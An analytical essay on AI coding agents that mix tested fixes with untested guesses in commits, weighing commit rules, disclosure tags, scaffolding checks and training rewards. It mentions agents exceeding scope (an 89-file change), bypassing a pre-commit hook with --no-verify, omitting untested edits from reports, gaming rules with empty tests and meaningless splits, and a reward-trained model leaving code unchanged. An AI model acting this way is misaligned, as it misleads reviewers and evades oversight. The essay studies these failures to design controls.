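Tools can usefully stop agents from committing code that doesn't run and make them put unverified edits in separate commits. A strict rule of one change per commit would achieve less, because a commit with one purpose can still contain a guess, and squash merging, a popular way to merge pull requests, combines separate commits into one. If agents also recorded in each commit what they had checked, reviewers and later developers could find the guesses.

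### Rules for human programmers

Under the Linux kernel's contributor guide, programmers should submit a separate patch for each logical change, so a bug fix and a speed improvement to the same driver should be two patches. According to *Posting patches*, in the kernel's documentation, reviewers may well pass over a patch that fixes a critical security bug, rearranges some data structures and reformats the code, and the important fix is then lost. Reviewers should be able to judge each patch by itself, and the kernel should still work after each one is applied.

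The same document warns against splitting too much. One developer sent 500 patches for a single file, which was unpopular on the mailing list. Another mistake is to add a large component over several patches and switch it on only in the last. If the component has a bug, bisecting leads to the last patch even though the faulty line is in an earlier one, because nothing used the new code until then.

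Under Google's guidance for its engineers, a change of 100 lines is usually reasonable, one of 1,000 lines is usually too large, and reviewers may reject a change for its size alone. Limits like these would catch an agent that rewrites half a project, but not a one-line guess. They would easily allow the shop commit, which combines a loop correction and test (edit A), a guard against a missing customer (edit B) and a longer timeout (edit C).

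These rules mostly concern purpose and size, but the kernel also has a rule about evidence. Authors should benchmark changes that affect performance and include a summary of the results with the patch.

### Disclosing AI assistance

The Linux kernel project changed its rules on AI assistance repeatedly in 2026. It originally asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and model version (*AI Coding Assistants*). In July, Brauner shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (*coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, 2026), arguing that model names gave companies free advertising and added little useful information.

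In October, Sasha Levin, whose Linux 6.15 patch had helped start the debate, proposed dropping the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 commits in the upcoming Linux 7.3 carried it, although developers probably used AI far more often. Some contributors didn't know about the tag, and others deliberately left it out. Posch wrote in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) that the removal seemed certain, and the current Linux kernel documentation no longer asks for the tag.

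Contributors still have to disclose their tools. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, they should state which tools they used, which parts of the contribution those tools affected and how they tested it. Maintainers may then ask for more tests, review the patch later than others or reject it. According to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers now want this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches.

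A cover letter suits information that only reviewers need. Corbet (2025), in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, reports that the kernel developer Jakub Kicinski thought the choice of tool mattered only during review. Others wanted a permanent record so that they could find every patch from a particular tool, spot patterns in its bugs or trace copyright problems. A cover letter is poorly suited to this because its text does not become part of the commit history.

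Evidence about an edit is more worth keeping permanently. A developer who months later traces a frozen order page to the shop's timeout will probably check the commit message to see whether anyone tested the longer timeout.

Disclosure can lead a maintainer to read the whole patch more carefully, and the kernel's rules make a named person answerable for it, since only a human may sign off on a contribution. Separate commits can't do either of these things, but disclosure doesn't show which edit to doubt or make that edit easier to remove.

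A single label also covers very different ways of working. In *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), a mailing list thread about dropping the tag, one participant asked how much help should count, with cases ranging from a patch that a model wrote in one attempt to one that a person had carefully reviewed. Enforcement is difficult too. A reply to an earlier version of Brauner's patch pointed out that contributors can deny using a model and that nobody can prove otherwise.

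The kernel's procedure for AI-assisted bug fixes comes closer to addressing bundling. For any nontrivial bug, the assistant must try to write a script that reproduces it and must drop any fix that doesn't work. If it could not build or test the fix, it must say so explicitly, because maintainers "currently waste too much time" on unverified reports and untested fixes.

This rule has two gaps. It applies to the fix as a whole, so the agent in the shop example could comply by reporting edit A's test and leaving out the timeout. It also lets the assistant verify a fix by "re-running a complete analysis" instead of running the reproducer, which could mean that a model merely reads the code again.

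### Asking the model to keep the original code

The simplest control is a sentence in the prompt or in a project instructions file that the agent reads when it starts work. In their planted-bug experiment, Zhu and colleagues also tested each model with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added to the request.

The extra clause reduced the average excess edit distance from 0.195 to 0.131. If the model only inserts code, that is a drop from about 25 unnecessary tokens to about 16 in a function of median length. The average pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.49 to 3.05.

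Excess distance fell in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and the pass rate rose in 40 of them. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning, excess distance fell from 0.30 to 0.16, while it barely changed for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits. A group of smaller open-weight models also made smaller edits, and their average pass rate rose from 78.8% to 82.8%.

This makes the instruction a good default for bug fixes, but about two-thirds of the excess remained. The tasks also suited the instruction unusually well, because everything except the planted bugs was correct, while in a real project the code around a bug may be wrong too. Each model answered a single request, so the result doesn't show whether the effect would last through hours of work by an agent.

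An agent can also change less code without guessing less. If it followed the instruction, it might leave out the shop's guard (edit B), but it could still raise the timeout from 10 seconds to 60 (edit C), because that edit keeps nearly all of the original code.

### Declared scopes and single hunks

Scaffolding can go further by making the agent list the files or functions it will change before it edits anything. A program then compares the finished patch with that list and blocks any change outside it. This check would have caught the agent that changed 89 files when asked to remove three lines of unused code.

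The check catches more when the declared scope is narrow. It allows all three edits in the shop commit if the agent declares `list_orders` and its tests, but stops B and C if the agent declares only the loop condition and a new test. Agents often discover a necessary edit halfway through a task, so they need a way to add to a narrow scope. The scaffolding could require a reason for each addition and show the list to the reviewer.

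An agent also needs a way to commit some of its edits without the others. Git's staging area holds the changes that will go into the next commit. With `git add -p`, a programmer goes through the hunks one at a time and chooses which to stage. An agent that can't respond to interactive prompts can write a hunk to a file and stage it with `git apply --cached`. If two edits are on neighbouring lines, Git may show them as one hunk, and the agent has to split the hunk itself.

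When an agent stages only some of its edits, its test results may not apply to the commit. Suppose it has made edits A, B and C, stages only A and its test, runs the test suite and commits. The tests run on the files on disk, which still contain B and C, so they do not test the committed version. If A works only because of something in B, the tests can pass even though the commit is broken. The scaffolding can avoid this by checking out each commit in a separate folder and running the tests there.

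### Testing every commit and refusing some

Git can also run the tests after each commit in a series with `git rebase --exec`, which replays the commits one at a time, runs a chosen command after each and stops if the command fails. This enforces the kernel's rule that every version should work. It would not flag anything in the shop example, because all the tests pass after each of A, B and C.

The strongest control is to refuse a commit that fails a check. Git's pre-commit hook is a script that runs before Git records a commit and can block it, but an agent can easily skip the hook with the `--no-verify` option. Some agent software can prevent this. Claude Code, for example, can run a user's script that checks each command before the agent executes it and blocks those that skip the hook. A code host such as GitHub can also refuse to merge a pull request until its tests pass, but these checks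 normally cover only the latest version, not each earlier commit.

Deciding what the check should require is harder. Requiring all tests to pass would accept the original shop commit. Requiring at least one test that fails before the commit and passes after it would also accept that commit, because edit A's test meets the condition. That rule would also block correct refactorings and documentation changes, which can't have such a test.

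Applying the second requirement to each separate commit would encourage useless tests. The agent could commit edit C with a test that the timeout equals 60 seconds. That test would fail on the old code and pass on the new code whether or not slow responses had ever caused a missing page, so it provides no evidence for the guess behind the edit.

Refusing a commit works best for faults a program can detect, such as a version that doesn't build or a test that used to pass and now fails. For other faults, a tool can require the agent to report what it checked without requiring a test for every edit.

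### Merging can undo the split

Current agents can make separate commits. But in Willison's guide, the agent commits when the user asks it to, usually with a single command that records its changes. Aider, an open-source coding agent, commits automatically after each round of edits. In both cases, the boundary between commits depends on the conversation, so a tested fix and a guess from the same round end up in the same commit.

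Even carefully separated commits may be combined when a pull request is merged. GitHub offers three ways to merge. A merge commit keeps the original commits and adds one that joins them to the main branch, while rebase merging adds the commits one after another. Squash merging replaces them all with a single commit. Many teams like squashing because it keeps small corrections, such as "fix typo", out of the history.

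If the shop squashed a pull request with separate commits for A, B and C, reverting and bisecting would again treat the three edits as one. GitHub can copy the original messages into the new commit, so a later developer could still read that nobody tested the timeout.

Stacked pull requests solve this. The author opens one pull request for edit A, a second that builds on the first and adds B, and a third that adds C. Reviewers see only the new edit in each, and can approve the first without accepting the others. Because each pull request holds one edit, squashing still leaves the edits in separate commits. Google's guidance recommends stacking small changes this way so that authors can keep working while they wait for a review.

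The verified edits should come first in the stack. If the timeout came first, the tested fix would have to wait for a decision about that guess. A guess that doesn't depend on the verified edits can have its own pull request. Any correction to the first pull request in a stack has to be carried into the later ones, which used to be tedious, but agents can now do most of this work.

### Three commits that state their evidence

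A better version of the shop's commit would combine separation with a record of what the agent checked. The scaffolding could produce it in five steps:

1. Run the new 45-order test on the old code and record that it fails.
2. Commit edit A with its test, check out that version in a clean folder and run all the tests.
3. Commit edits B and C separately, and run all the tests after each.
4. Remove each of the two in turn from the final version and run the tests again.
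5. Mark any commit as unverified if no test result depended on it.

| Commit | Recorded by the scaffolding | Added by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fix missing last page of results (A) | New test fails on the old code and passes here; all other tests pass | I did not check how the real service numbers its pages |
| Unverified: return no orders if the customer is missing (B) | All tests pass with and without this edit; none runs the new line | Assumes that a missing customer means "no orders" |
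| Unverified: wait 60 seconds for the order service (C) | All tests pass with and without this edit | I saw no slow responses; the service's logs would show whether there are any |

This takes four runs of the full test suite and one run of a single test. The suite runs after A, after B and after C, and once more on a version with A and C but not B. Removing C from the final version gives the version after B, which the scaffolding has already tested. If the suite takes ten minutes, the checks take about 40 minutes instead of ten, though the runs can happen at the same time.

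The scaffolding should write the middle column because it ran the tests and has the results. Agents' reports are less reliable, as Yang and colleagues found when they compared reports with records of the work. Only the agent can supply the assumptions in the last column, and a reviewer should read them as its account of its reasoning.

Marking unverified edits in a fixed format would make them searchable. Git commits often end with structured lines called trailers, such as the Linux kernel's "Signed-off-by", and a project could add one for unverified edits. When the order page began to freeze, a developer could list the unverified commits that changed the page's file, find the timeout and revert it without losing the pagination fix.

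The record can become out of date if somebody reorders or combines the commits, because a test result applies only to one exact version of the code. The scaffolding then has to run the checks again. Willison describes commit history as "a deliberately authored story", and the kernel's guide also tells developers to divide the final code rather than preserve the path they took. Both are sensible ways to help readers, but they can require this extra testing.

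### What could go wrong

The most obvious drawback is that reviewers have more items to review. Three commits have three messages, and three pull requests may wait in three queues. But all the verified edits that serve one purpose can share a commit, so a patch with 24 hunks doesn't need 24 commits. A project can also keep the commits in one pull request and reserve separate pull requests for guesses that could do real harm. Often the agent should mention a guess in the pull request instead of committing it. For example, it could say that slow responses might be another cause and let the maintainers decide whether to investigate.

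Some edits can't be separated, such as the two that switched the default storage system in Jiang and colleagues' example. A verified fix may also depend on a guessed value. The fix and the value then have to share a commit, and the statement has to name the guessed value and what depends on it. Even edits that can run separately may be hard to revert separately if later commits change the same lines.

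Agents might also split their work only to satisfy the rule. An agent that must keep commits small could make one commit for each file, or add unused code first and switch it on at the end, which would mislead anyone bisecting. Scaffolding can check that each version runs and can sometimes detect unused code, but no program can reliably tell whether a commit makes one sensible change. This risk is a good reason to avoid numerical size limits, which are the easiest rules to satisfy with a meaningless split.

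A strict rule could discourage useful clean-up. If renaming a confusing variable requires another commit, another test run and perhaps another review, an agent told to finish quickly will leave the old name. Over time, the code may become harder to maintain. Agents make it less tedious to separate a refactoring from a fix, but the extra review still takes time. Projects should therefore probably follow Google in allowing small clean-ups inside other changes, at least where the compiler or existing tests check them well.

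The last objection is that a guess may look more credible in its own commit. The timeout looked like an afterthought in the original shop commit, but readers might mistake it for an established fix if it had a separate commit with a confident message. RucTangle's mistaken message about "redundant" line breaks similarly misled a model that was trying to repair the code.

The natural remedy is to put "unverified" in the commit title, as the Chromium developer did when he called his commit a speculative fix. No experiment here tests whether reviewers would review a commit more carefully if it had that label. They might stop noticing the label if most commits had it, so the scaffolding should use it only for edits that change what the program does.

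The kernel's guide acknowledges that fewer people will look at patches "known to be half-baked", so contributors also have a reason to leave an honest label off. The kernel's experience with "Assisted-by" suggests that many would do so. An automatic label doesn't rely on the author's honesty, and projects can treat any commit without a statement as unverified.

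## Should models be trained to keep their edits small and separate?

Training can make a model's edits smaller without reducing the share of bugs it fixes, at least for small models that repair single functions. But a reward that counts only passing tests can make edits larger. Even a small edit may be a guess, and no published experiment seems to have trained models to put guesses in separate commits or to state which edits they checked. The best target for training is probably accurate reports of which edits the model checked, and scaffolding could supply the test results needed to score them.

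### How training could cause bundling

Developers train coding models partly by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

The simplest reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The shop agent would earn 1 for only correcting the loop (edit A), and it would still earn 1 if it also added a guard against a missing customer (edit B) and lengthened the timeout (edit C). *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSWE, an open-source coding agent (not the benchmark of the same name), was rewarded in training only for completing the task.

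Rewarding a model only for correctness can make its edits larger. In *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), Ke, Zhang and colleagues used such a reward to train models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing chips. As training went on, the models fixed more bugs but also changed more code, until the number of changed lines exceeded 60% of the length of the buggy program.

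This demonstrates the effect for small models and short programs. The same thing might explain over-editing by commercial agents, but that is conjecture, since their rewards are mostly secret. Claude Opus 4.7 makes nearly minimal repairs, so learning to write working code does not inevitably lead to over-editing.

Many human commits are tangled, so training on them could also teach models to bundle changes. A model trained on the message "Fix missing last page of results" paired with a patch that also changes a timeout might learn to include extra changes with a fix. This is conjecture too. Testing it would require training the same model on tangled and untangled versions of the same commits, and none of the studies here did that.

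The closest evidence comes from *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne et al., 2025). Its early training examples showed the model only the files a developer had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it was given. *SWE-RL* corrected this by adding relevant files the developer had not changed. Training data can therefore teach a model to make needless edits, but the cause here was the choice of files, not tangled commits.

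### Agents' commits as training data

If human commits are poor examples, agents' commits might be better. *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 1.8 million code changes that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor made with people on GitHub between April and early October 2025. Their median description was 383 characters long, compared with 43 in an earlier collection of human commits.

Zi and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on the Python changes and tested them on HumanEvalFix, a set of 164 short functions in which people had planted bugs. The table shows the share of attempts that fixed the bug.

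| Model | Before fine-tuning | After human commits | After AgentPack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder 1.3B | 19% | 20% | 32% |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 39% | 45% | 50% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 24% | 28% | 36% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34% | 33% | 34% |

Three of the four models improved more with AgentPack than with the human collection. But AgentPack's Python portion has about 119,000 examples, more than twice as many as the human collection, and the examples are longer. The larger gains may come from more data, clearer descriptions or better code, and the experiment did not separate these.

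The gains also don't show that agents' commits are less tangled. An earlier abstract for the paper described agents' changes as "more narrowly scoped" than people's, but the current version omits this. One of the paper's examples is a Claude Code commit that adds a search feature, changes a default message, and fixes type errors and style problems in several other components. The researchers' classifier labeled it a bug fix, a new feature and a refactoring. A model trained on such commits could learn bundling from agents instead of from people.

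AgentPack is even less suited to teaching a model to report its checks, because it omits the agents' commands and test results. For example, one Codex description of a documentation change lists only the command `npm test` under "Testing". It gives no result, and the change would not affect the tests anyway. A model can learn from such examples how agents write about testing, but not whether what they write is true.

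### Rewarding similarity to a human patch

An early way to discourage extra edits was to compare the model's patch with the one a developer had written. In SWE-RL, an answer in the wrong format scored −1, and any other answer scored between 0 and 1 based on the similarity of the two patches. The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of both patches. If the developer's patch has 100 characters and the model reproduces all of them and adds 50 more, it scores 200/250, or 0.8.

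Wei and colleagues used this reward to train a 70-billion-parameter model that solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a strong result for its size in February 2025. The method needs no tests, so it works on projects that are hard to run. But if the developer mixed a renaming into the fix, the model scores highest by reproducing the renaming too. The reward is also low for a correct fix that uses different code, and almost 1 for a patch with one wrong character.

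Later work moved away from comparing text. *Satori-SWE* (2025) concluded that text matching alone may not be a reliable reward for software tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) got better results when a language model judged how similar the two patches were in meaning.

### Rewarding small repairs of planted bugs

Zhu and colleagues had a cleaner reference, because they planted the bugs and knew the smallest repair. After measuring over-editing in existing models, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 4,141 broken programs and compared four methods:

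- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model learned to reproduce the smallest repair.
- **Rejection sampling:** the model wrote eight repairs for each program, then learned from the three working ones closest to the smallest repair.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO):** the model learned to prefer the working repair with the smallest edit over the one with the largest.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model wrote 16 repairs for each program and received a reward for each.

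The reward was −0.2 for a failed repair and 0.1 minus the excess edit distance for one that passed. As in the earlier experiment, excess edit distance is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the smallest repair.

The researchers tested each method on the bug types used in training and on 20 unseen types, such as swapping `min` and `max`. They also checked general coding ability on LiveCodeBench, where the model had scored 32.6% before this training.

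| Method | Passed, seen bug types | Passed, unseen types | Excess distance, unseen types | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the model to reverse the bugs it had seen. It failed on more than half of the bug types it had not seen, so its tiny excess there reflects only the easier cases. Reinforcement learning passed about as many tasks as DPO with roughly half the excess, and it was the only method that did not reduce general coding ability.

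In a separate comparison with one bug per program, reinforcement learning cut the model's excess from 0.089 to 0.024 but barely raised the share of tasks it passed, from 74.5% to 75.3%. Zhu and colleagues got nearly the same results as full training when they trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged model. They conclude that minimal editing is more a preference than a new skill. A team could therefore load an adapter for bug fixes and remove it for refactoring.

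The edit penalty looked unusually helpful because the bugs were planted. The rest of each program was correct and the smallest edit was always a right answer, so a reward based only on edit size, with no score for passing the tests, still produced a 77.5% pass rate. In ordinary projects, the rest of the code may also contain bugs, and the smallest edit may not be a right answer.

The trained 4-billion-parameter model also made smaller edits when fixing real Java bugs confined to one method, changing an average of 35 tokens instead of 52. Its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. With pass rates this low, we can't tell whether small edits would be enough for most real bugs.

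### Penalizing size only after success

Ke and colleagues designed their reward to protect correctness. An incorrect repair earns 0, and a correct one earns:

reward = 1 − T × β × P

P is a number between 0 and 1 that compares the repair's size with that of the model's other correct repairs of the same program. An S-shaped function computes P from how many standard deviations the repair is above or below the average size. T switches the penalty on when a large enough share of the attempts at that program succeed, and β sets the penalty's strength.

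In the best setting, the penalty applied only when at least 80% of attempts succeeded, and β was 0.05. A repair of average size earned a reward of 0.975, while one a standard deviation larger earned about 0.963. The difference is tiny, but the training method compares attempts at the same program, so when every attempt is correct, size alone determines which ones it reinforces.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. A minimal repair passes all the tests and changes no more lines than the reference.

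| Training | Python: passed | Python: minimal | Verilog: passed | Verilog: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and size | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The size penalty removed the growth in edits without lowering the pass rate. The Python result is the better evidence because people wrote the bugs in its test set. For Verilog, language models inserted the bugs in both the training and test programs, which came from the same collection. The trained model may therefore have learned to recognize that kind of bug.

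Training with the size penalty made the smaller model's patches somewhat less varied. On Python, its chance of fixing a bug in one attempt rose from 54% to 79%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts fell from 86% to 81%. With the correctness-only reward, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten rose to 88%. A team that generates many patches and picks the best might therefore prefer the model trained without the size penalty.

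### When a model edits too little

Zhong and colleagues tried to reduce the extra edits that models make to other models' code. They multiplied two scores. The similarity score is:

similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × model's edit size ÷ developer's edit size)

Edit size here is (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1). The execution score gives 0.2 for code that compiles, up to 0.4 for tests that passed before and still pass, and up to 0.4 for tests that used to fail and now pass.

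They used this reward to train Olmo3 7B, which made the largest edits in their study, on 355 Rust tasks. Olmo's average edit size on functions written by Qwen3.5 fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on their relative scale, and the share of its edits that passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. Its edits also passed more tests on code by the three other models, but slightly fewer on its own code. A strict prompt asking for minimal edits did not consistently make edits smaller.

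However, the trained model returned the function unchanged in 19.94% of cases, although every task required an edit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model leaves code alone when it can't work out the edit. It also sometimes failed to carry a renamed type through the code, which they attribute to the similarity score.

The arithmetic helps explain this. An unchanged function that compiles and passes its old tests has an execution score of 0.6 and a similarity score close to 1, so it earns about 0.6. A perfect edit of the same size as the developer's earns 1 ÷ 1.33, or 0.75. If the model changes 50% more characters and 50% more lines than the developer, a perfect edit earns about 0.57, slightly less than leaving the function unchanged. Only 19% to 37% of the unchanged functions compiled, so leaving the code alone often earned nothing, but an edit that does not compile also earns nothing.

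### How a size penalty can favor a bad patch

Suppose the shop's order service sometimes reports too few pages. The correct six-line repair requests pages until it receives an empty one. A careful programmer would add three more lines, which no test covers, to stop the loop after a maximum number of pages in case a faulty service never sends an empty one. A one-line shortcut that always fetches three pages passes every test except one with 65 orders.

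Let the reward be the share of tests passed minus a penalty for each changed line:

| Patch | Lines changed | Tests passed | No penalty | 0.01 per line | 0.05 per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.80** |
| Always fetch three pages | 1 | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 | **0.85** |
| Fetch until a page is empty | 6 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | **0.94** | 0.70 |
| Same, with the safeguard | 9 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

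Without a penalty, adding the safeguard doesn't lower the score, but neither would adding three lines of useless code. Any per-line penalty lowers the score for adding the safeguard. At 0.01 per line, the correct repair scores highest, but the wrong shortcut overtakes it at 0.02. At 0.05, the shortcut scores highest, and even doing nothing scores higher than the correct repair.

Ke and colleagues' reward avoids the first problem because a passing repair always earns more than a failing one. But when they strengthened the penalty by raising β to 0.2 and applied it once half of the attempts succeeded, the Python pass rate fell to 85.1%, below the untrained model's 86.3%. In Zhu and colleagues' reward, a working repair with an excess above 0.3 earns less than a failed one. This makes sense for one-token bugs but could be harmful where good repairs vary in length.

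Neither reward protects an untested safeguard. Zhu and colleagues' formula could even give a higher reward for omitting one that the reference repair includes. Suppose the reference for the original shop bug corrects the loop and adds the guard, but no test checks the guard. With the token counts from the earlier example, a model that reproduces the reference receives a reward of 0.1, while one that leaves out the guard has an excess of about −0.16 and receives 0.26.

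### What should training reward?

Small edits are the easiest target to train for because a program can measure an edit's size. They suit bug fixes, but a feature or a requested refactoring may need a large patch. A size penalty also does little to discourage short speculative changes, such as the shop's longer timeout.

Separate commits are harder to score. A trainer could reward agreement with developers' own commits, but the model would then learn to mix unrelated changes where developers do. The trainer could instead check that each commit runs and that undoing it breaks some tests, much as *AtomicCommitBench* does. But undoing a commit that contains only a speculative change usually breaks no tests, so this reward would encourage agents to put the speculative change in the same commit as a tested fix. Any reward for splitting would need to exempt commits that the agent marks as unverified.

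Training the agent to describe its edits accurately addresses bundling more directly. The agent could label each edit as tested or untested, and the training program could then undo the edits one at a time and compare the test results with the labels. In the shop example, the agent would get full marks for labeling A as tested and B and C as untested. It could keep a useful guard and still score well, and it would gain nothing by labeling the timeout as tested.

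A trainer could also ask the agent how likely an untested edit is to be right, then check the edit with hidden tests. One suitable penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the edit is right, 0 if it is wrong). If edits like B are right 70% of the time, an agent that always says 70% has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while one that always says 100% averages 0.30. The agent gets the lowest average penalty by reporting its real chance of being right, but someone has to write hidden tests that cover the edit.

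This approach could fail in familiar ways if the tests are meaningless or the edits depend on each other. A trainer could check claims in ordinary prose with a detector like the one Yang and colleagues built, but a model trained against that detector might learn to make the kinds of false claims it misses.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers already publish standards that support honest reporting. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) introduced the current version of the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, and should do work people can rely on. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that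 they should make errors and risks visible.

Under those principles, an agent should disclose that it never saw a slow response. They are less clear about whether it should have changed the timeout at all. OpenAI's earlier explanation, *our approach to the model spec*, says agents are expected to fill in details missing from their instructions while carefully controlling side effects. An agent could plausibly count a longer timeout as one of those details.

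Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is more specific about scope. It says Claude should stay within what people have asked and authorized it to do, and be honest about what it did, what it didn't do, and how confident it is. It also says Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, but not necessarily fix them. In the shop example, that would mean mentioning slow responses as a possible second cause and leaving the timeout alone.

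These documents describe how models are meant to behave, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which gives models little guidance on difficult cases. Deciding whether to include a small, plausible, untested edit is often difficult.

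### Training compared with scaffolding

| | Training | Scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every use of one model, including projects without tests | Any model, but only in projects that install it |
| Ease of checking | Requires measuring many patches, and repeating this for each new model | Anyone can rerun the tests recorded for a commit |
| Cost | A training run for each model | Extra test runs for each patch |
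| Main way to fail | The model leaves out edits that the task needs | The agent satisfies the rules with empty tests or meaningless splits |

The best argument for training is that it would reduce unrequested edits even when people use models on scripts and small projects that have no tests or commit rules, as many do. But most teams can't retrain a commercial model, so they depend on its developer to do it.

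Training a small model can take little compute. Zhu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model needed about three hours on eight A100 graphics processors for 100 training steps. The leading models are far larger, and their developers would also have to check that learning to keep bug fixes small didn't make the models worse at building features. Scaffolding takes little work to set up but adds time to every task, such as the extra 30 minutes of testing in the shop example.

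Some of these failures are also easier to notice than others. A reviewer can see a pointless test or a strange split in the patch, but will notice a safeguard that a trained model left out only by thinking of it independently. That is a good reason to keep any size penalty mild and to test trained models for missing edits as well as extra ones.

Training can't replace the test record either. Even a model that nearly always describes its checks accurately will sometimes be wrong, and a reviewer can't tell when without seeing the results. Better training would still help agents state their assumptions, which scaffolding can't supply.
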